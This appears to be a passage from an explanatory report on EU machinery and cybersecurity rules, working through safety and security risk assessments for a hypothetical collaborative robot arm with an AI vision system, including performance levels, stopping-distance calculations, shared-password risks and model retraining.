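Manufacturers wanted a longer delay. CECIMO, an association of machine-tool makers, warns in its *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) that people may interpret and apply the new requirements differently because they have to fit with other new laws. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, industry representatives asked to move the rules on corruption and logging to 11 December 2027, so that manufacturers could prepare for both laws at once, and to delay the AI provisions by at least 24 more months. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone the rules on corruption and logging, and in August EUROGIP still gave 20 January 2027 as their starting date.

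### A safety assessment for one robot arm

Suppose a company with 12 employees builds a workstation for a car-parts factory. A collaborative robot arm takes metal brackets out of a bin and loads them into a milling machine. An AI vision system finds the brackets, which lie in the bin at random angles. A worker at the next bench reaches into the shared area every two minutes to collect finished parts.

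The company follows ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machinery risks, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots. The new edition includes some cybersecurity requirements, as well as requirements for collaborative work that used to be in a separate document. It also treats collaboration as a property of the whole application, including the part the gripper holds, rather than of the arm alone.

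The assessment begins with the limits of use. The arm will carry brackets of up to 3 kg for 4,000 hours a year, beside trained adults. The company also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching in to free a jammed bracket without stopping the arm.

Next, the company lists the hazards. The arm could crush a hand against the milling machine, cut a hand with a bracket's sharp edge, or drop a bracket on a foot. For each hazard, the company considers how severe the injury could be, how often somebody is exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether the person could avoid harm.

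If a risk is too high, the company must first try to remove the hazard by changing the design, then add guards and protective devices, and finally use warnings and training for the risks that remain. Here the company rounds the gripper's edges but can't do the same to the customer's brackets, so it adds a laser scanner that stops the arm when a hand comes close.

### How reliable the scanner has to be

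ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, uses a risk graph to decide how reliable such a protection must be. The assessor answers three questions about the danger that would exist without it. The answers lead to a performance level from a, the least demanding, to e:

| Injury | Exposure | Can the person avoid harm? | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare or short | Possible | a |
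| Slight | Rare or short | Scarcely possible | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | Possible | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | Scarcely possible | c |
| Serious | Rare or short | Possible | c |
| Serious | Rare or short | Scarcely possible | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | Possible | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | Scarcely possible | e |

A crushed hand is a serious injury because it may never heal fully. Reaching in every two minutes is frequent exposure. The third answer depends on the arm's speed. At 1 metre per second, the worker would have almost no time to pull away, so the scanner would need level e. At 0.25 metres per second, an alert worker can usually avoid the arm, so level d is enough.

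Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and level e less than one per 10 million. At 4,000 operating hours a year, these limits correspond to one dangerous failure in 250 years and one in 2,500 years. The standard also sets requirements for the system's structure and its ability to detect faults, so a low calculated failure rate is not enough by itself.

Safety laser scanners commonly reach level d but not e. The company therefore limits the arm to 0.25 metres per second, which is slower than the customer wanted but makes any collision less violent.

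The company can now calculate how far from the arm the scanner must detect a hand. Suppose the hand moves at 2 metres per second, the scanner and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.1 seconds to stop, moving 0.0125 metres as it does so:

2 × (0.1 + 0.1) + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.0125 ≈ 0.44 metres

The first term is how far the hand travels before the arm stops, and the other two are how far the arm travels towards the hand. A real calculation would add margins for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach in before the scanner detects it.

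### Why the AI camera should not be the only protection

The customer asks why the workstation needs a scanner when the AI vision system already watches the area and could detect people too. Suppose the system notices 99.9% of approaching hands. With 30 approaches an hour, it misses:

30 × 0.001 = 0.03 hands an hour, or one every 33 hours

Level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the camera fails to protect the worker about 30,000 times more often than the level permits. To match level d, it could miss no more than one hand in 30 million. The comparison is rough, because the standard's figure mainly describes hardware breakdowns and the camera can miss a hand while its hardware is working, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

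To be 95% confident of such a low rate, the company would need about 90 million test approaches without a miss. At 30 an hour, that would take more than 340 years. Simulation could speed up the testing, but only if the simulated hands were realistic.

Using AI for protection could also make an independent assessment necessary. The Regulation requires one for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Gowling WLG reads this as covering any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function. A narrower reading is possible, because a model that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes does not evolve in the factory. The company could ask an assessment body before choosing a design, or avoid the question by using the camera only to find brackets.

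It chooses the second option. If the camera misses a bracket, the arm picks up nothing. If the camera mistakes a hand for a bracket, the scanner should stop the arm.

### A security assessment for the same arm

The safety assessment assumes that the speed limit stays at 0.25 metres per second and the scanner boundary at 0.44 metres. In the security assessment, the company examines who could change these settings, using IEC 62443-3-2, a standard for assessing the security of industrial control systems.

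The assessment first divides the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and lists the connections between them. Each zone gets a target security level. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple methods and few resources. Level 3 protects against attackers who use sophisticated methods and understand industrial systems, and level 4 against those who also have extensive resources and strong motivation.

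| Zone | Equipment | Worst likely result of a compromise | Target level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Computers that plan production | Wrong orders, delays | 1 |
| Workstation | The arm's main controller, AI vision system | Stopped production, spoiled brackets | 2 |
| Remote service | The integrator's support connection, technicians' laptops | A way into the workstation | 2 |
| Safety | Scanner, safety controller, emergency stop | Serious injury | 3 |

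These targets are judgements, and another team might assign level 3 to the remote service because an intruder could use it to reach so much else.

The company then lists threats for each zone and connection. An intruder could enter through an office computer and send commands to the arm, as the Universal Robots flaw would have allowed. A technician's infected laptop could alter the safety settings. Someone could tamper with a new vision model before the factory installs it, or confuse the camera by leaving a printed pattern in the bin.

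For each threat, the company estimates the risk, chooses protections and estimates the risk again, much as the assessment of Gemini did. It puts a firewall between the office and the workstation, keeps the support connection off until a worker switches it on, and has the vision system reject any model without a valid digital signature. The signature would stop an outsider from replacing the model on its way to the factory, but it would not reveal a backdoor planted during training, before the company signed the model.

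The remaining risk is that a printed pattern could still make the arm miss brackets and slow production, which the factory may accept because the scanner works without the camera. The standard leaves final approval to the asset owner, here the factory. This makes sense because the factory loses the production, but the worker should also have a say because they could be injured.

The integrator also has to record its assumptions, such as the firewall between the office and the workstation. If the factory later removes the firewall to make data collection easier, the assessment no longer describes the system.

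### When one intruder disables several protections

The arm now has three protections against injury: the speed limit, the scanner, and a force limit that stops the arm when it hits something. Suppose random faults put each of them out of action 0.1% of the time. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three are out of action at a given moment is:

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a billion

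But suppose a technician can change all three from a laptop with the same password. An intruder who obtains the password can disable them together. If this happens once in 100 years and the factory takes a day to notice, the chance at a given moment is:

1/100 × 1/365 ≈ 27 in a million

That is about 27,000 times as high, although the equipment is just as reliable as before. ISO 13849-1 does consider causes that can defeat several parts at once, such as a power surge or overheating. But an intruder who can see the workstation might time an attack for when a worker reaches in, whereas the timing of a power surge doesn't depend on what the worker is doing.

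An intruder may not even need to disable the scanner. Raising the speed limit from 0.25 to 1 metre per second would make the arm need 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. The safe distance would then be:

2 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres

The scanner would still detect the hand at 0.44 metres, as the company intended, so a test of the scanner would find no fault, but the arm could hit the hand before stopping. The worker would also have much less chance of avoiding the arm, so the risk graph would now require level e, and the scanner meets only level d.

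Feng and colleagues argue that assessing safety and security separately can miss risks of this kind. The safety engineer knows that the scanner boundary depends on the arm's speed, and the security engineer knows that both settings share a password, but neither fact looks alarming on its own.

The company can bring them together by asking, for each protection, who can change it, from where, and what else the same access would let them change:

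| Protection | Before the joint review | After the joint review |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Anyone with the shared password can change it remotely | The safety controller enforces it, and changing it takes a physical key |
| Scanner | Same password | Separate password, and only from a cable at the workstation |
| Force limit | Same password | Fixed at the factory for this job |
| Emergency stop | Wired directly to the motor power | No change |

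After these changes, an intruder on the network can stop the arm or make it drop brackets, but would need an accomplice in the building to remove the protections. The key protects the worker only if staff use it properly, which staff at the Saudi plant hit by Triton did not do.

### When the model changes, and who must reassess it

A year later, the factory starts making a new bracket and wants the vision system to recognise it. The factory's obligations depend on who changes the model and what the model controls.

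Under the Regulation, a "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change, made after a machine has been sold, that the manufacturer had not "foreseen or planned" and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either a new guard or protective device that involves altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Under Article 18, whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the risk assessment.

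This leads to different results for three possible changes:

- The integrator sends an improved model that it had planned from the start. This is not a substantial modification, but the integrator is still responsible for the machine's safety and has to check that the new model fits its original assessment. If an independent body approved the model, the integrator may also need to consult that body.
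- The factory retrains the model on photographs of the new bracket. The scanner still protects the worker, so this is probably not a substantial modification. But EU workplace law still requires the factory to keep its equipment safe, and it should check whether the new bracket is heavier or sharper than the old one.
- The factory trains the camera to detect people, and lets the arm move at 1 metre per second when the camera sees nobody. This increases the risk and would require new protection and changes to the safety controls. The factory would almost certainly become the manufacturer of the modified machine.

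The definition of a substantial modification may leave a gap. Suppose a factory did use AI to detect workers, and retraining made it overlook people in dark gloves. The risk would have increased, but the factory might fix it by training the model again, without adding a guard or altering the safety controls. On a literal reading, the faulty retraining might then not count as a substantial modification.

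The Cyber Resilience Act has its own definition of a substantial modification: a change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. The Commission's guidance of July 2026 covers such changes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands*. Retraining a model could count as a substantial modification under one law but not the other.

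Whoever retrains a model that detects people should not rely on its average score. Suppose a test contains 9,500 approaches by people standing up and 500 by people crouching. The old model misses 19 standing people and 1 crouching person, while the new model misses 2 standing people and 8 crouching people. Total misses fall from 20 to 10, but the miss rate for crouching people rises from 0.2% to 1.6%. A worker who often kneels to pick up dropped brackets would be less safe with the new model.

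A model that keeps learning in the factory is harder to assess, because it soon differs from the version that was tested. Perlo and colleagues argue that existing rules for robots suit such systems badly. The Regulation addresses this by restricting the learning. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a danger, and a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond "its defined task and movement space". The manufacturer must also assess the changes in behaviour that it intends the machine to learn. The arm could therefore learn a better way to grip a bracket, but it could not shorten its own safe working distance from the bench.

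### How the assessment changes in a home

Suppose the integrator puts a similar arm on wheels and sells it to families to unload dishwashers. The factory could train its workers and mark the shared area on the floor, but a home has visitors, pets and children, and some children are too young to read the instructions.

The Machinery Regulation may not apply to this robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum is probably exempt, but a robot that helps a disabled person out of bed is harder to classify. Exempt products must still meet the safety requirements of those rules.

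ISO 13482, first published in 2014, is a better starting point than the factory standards. It covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that do household tasks, devices that support a person's movements, and robots that carry people. It does not cover toys, so it would not have helped with Eiliko.

A robot that handles kitchen knives could cause a serious injury, the family is near it every day, and a toddler could hardly get out of its way, so the risk graph would require level e for its protections. Changing the design would be better than fitting a more reliable sensor. If the owner puts the knives away and the arm is too light and slow to cause more than a bruise, the injury counts as slight and the required level falls to c. The company should not simply copy the contact limits for factory cobots, because those limits were set for adult workers.

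The security assessment of a home robot also needs different assumptions. A household has no engineer to divide its network into zones, and the robot may share the Wi-Fi with a child's tablet. The maker therefore has to build in the protection that the factory provided for itself.

ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer devices, begins with a ban on universal default passwords, which would have ruled out the shared password on the Yarbo mowers. Under the standard, makers should also accept reports of flaws and keep software updated. Binding security rules for internet-connected radio equipment have applied since 2025. The Cyber Resilience Act will replace those rules on 11 December 2027, according to Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs*.

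The Act includes cloud services that the maker is responsible for and the product cannot work without, so it should cover faults like those at DJI and SharkNinja better than a test of the robot alone would. An assessor who examined only the vacuum might have missed the mistake on the server.

Families may also care more about harms that a machinery assessment leaves out, such as spying and frightening speech, so the maker should rate these separately from physical safety.

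### Invented probabilities

Critics can fairly object that a figure such as one break-in every 100 years is made up. Engineers can test thousands of relays and count how many fail, but nobody has comparable records of attacks on robot arms, and attackers change their methods when defences improve. People may trust such a figure more than they should because it looks precise.

The company can check whether its decision depends on the guess. If a break-in happened once in 10 years instead of 100, the chance that all three protections were out of action would be about 270 in a million. If it happened once in 1,000 years, the chance would be about 3 in a million. Both are far above the 1 in a billion chance from random faults, so the company should separate the passwords either way. If the decision did change within the plausible range of break-in rates, the company would need better evidence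 or a more cautious design.

For severe injuries, the assessor could also ignore likelihood and use a fixed rule, such as that no single person should be able to remove every protection over the network. This avoids having to guess the likelihood, but applying such a rule to every minor hazard could be expensive.

The law still requires judgement, because deciding whether an attack is "reasonably foreseeable" also means estimating how likely it is. Many robotics experts had doubts about such attacks in 2017, but researchers have now published so many working methods that a manufacturer would find it hard to justify the same doubts.

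### The cost for small firms

Large manufacturers can spread the cost of an assessment over many machines. If the assessment costs €40,000, a company that sells 1,000 identical workstations pays €40 for each. Our integrator, which sells 10 a year in different designs, might pay €4,000 or more for each. Small firms may respond by offering fewer custom machines or by copying an old assessment without checking that it fits the new machine.

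The Commission pays particular attention to small firms in its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act and includes worked examples, but the guidance is more than 80 pages long. The Act exempts small manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. A small integrator can also save money by reusing a certified scanner and the arm maker's security documents, though it still has to examine how the parts work together. The shared password in the example, for instance, would not have appeared in any supplier's documents.

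Workers should get the same protection whatever the size of the firm that built the workstation, because a small firm's workstation can crush a hand as easily as a large firm's. Public bodies could lower small firms' costs without weakening that protection by publishing model assessments for common jobs, such as loading a milling machine.

### Standards that lag behind AI

A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has recognised for a particular law, can presume that its machine meets the requirements the standard covers. EUROGIP noted in August 2026 that no such standard for AI existed under the Machinery Regulation. Until one does, manufacturers can use standards recognised under the AI Act, where these exist and cover the same requirements.

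Manufacturers must still assess AI even though there is no standard for it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to use current technical standards and, to limit their liability, also to take account of the state of science and technology. That could include research on printed patches and model backdoors, which a small integrator is unlikely to keep up with.

The older methods are also hard to apply to AI. The company can use the risk graph to work out that it needs level d, but ISO 13849-1 offers no established way to show that a neural network reaches it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on AI and functional safety, describes possible approaches but does not set requirements. Feng and colleagues cite the report as a sign that safety and security are converging.

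A compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) would let the Commission write common specifications for several product laws, including the Machinery Regulation, where standards are missing or insufficient. Officials could produce these faster than a standards committee, but like the committee, they would have no agreed test for how often a camera may overlook a hand.
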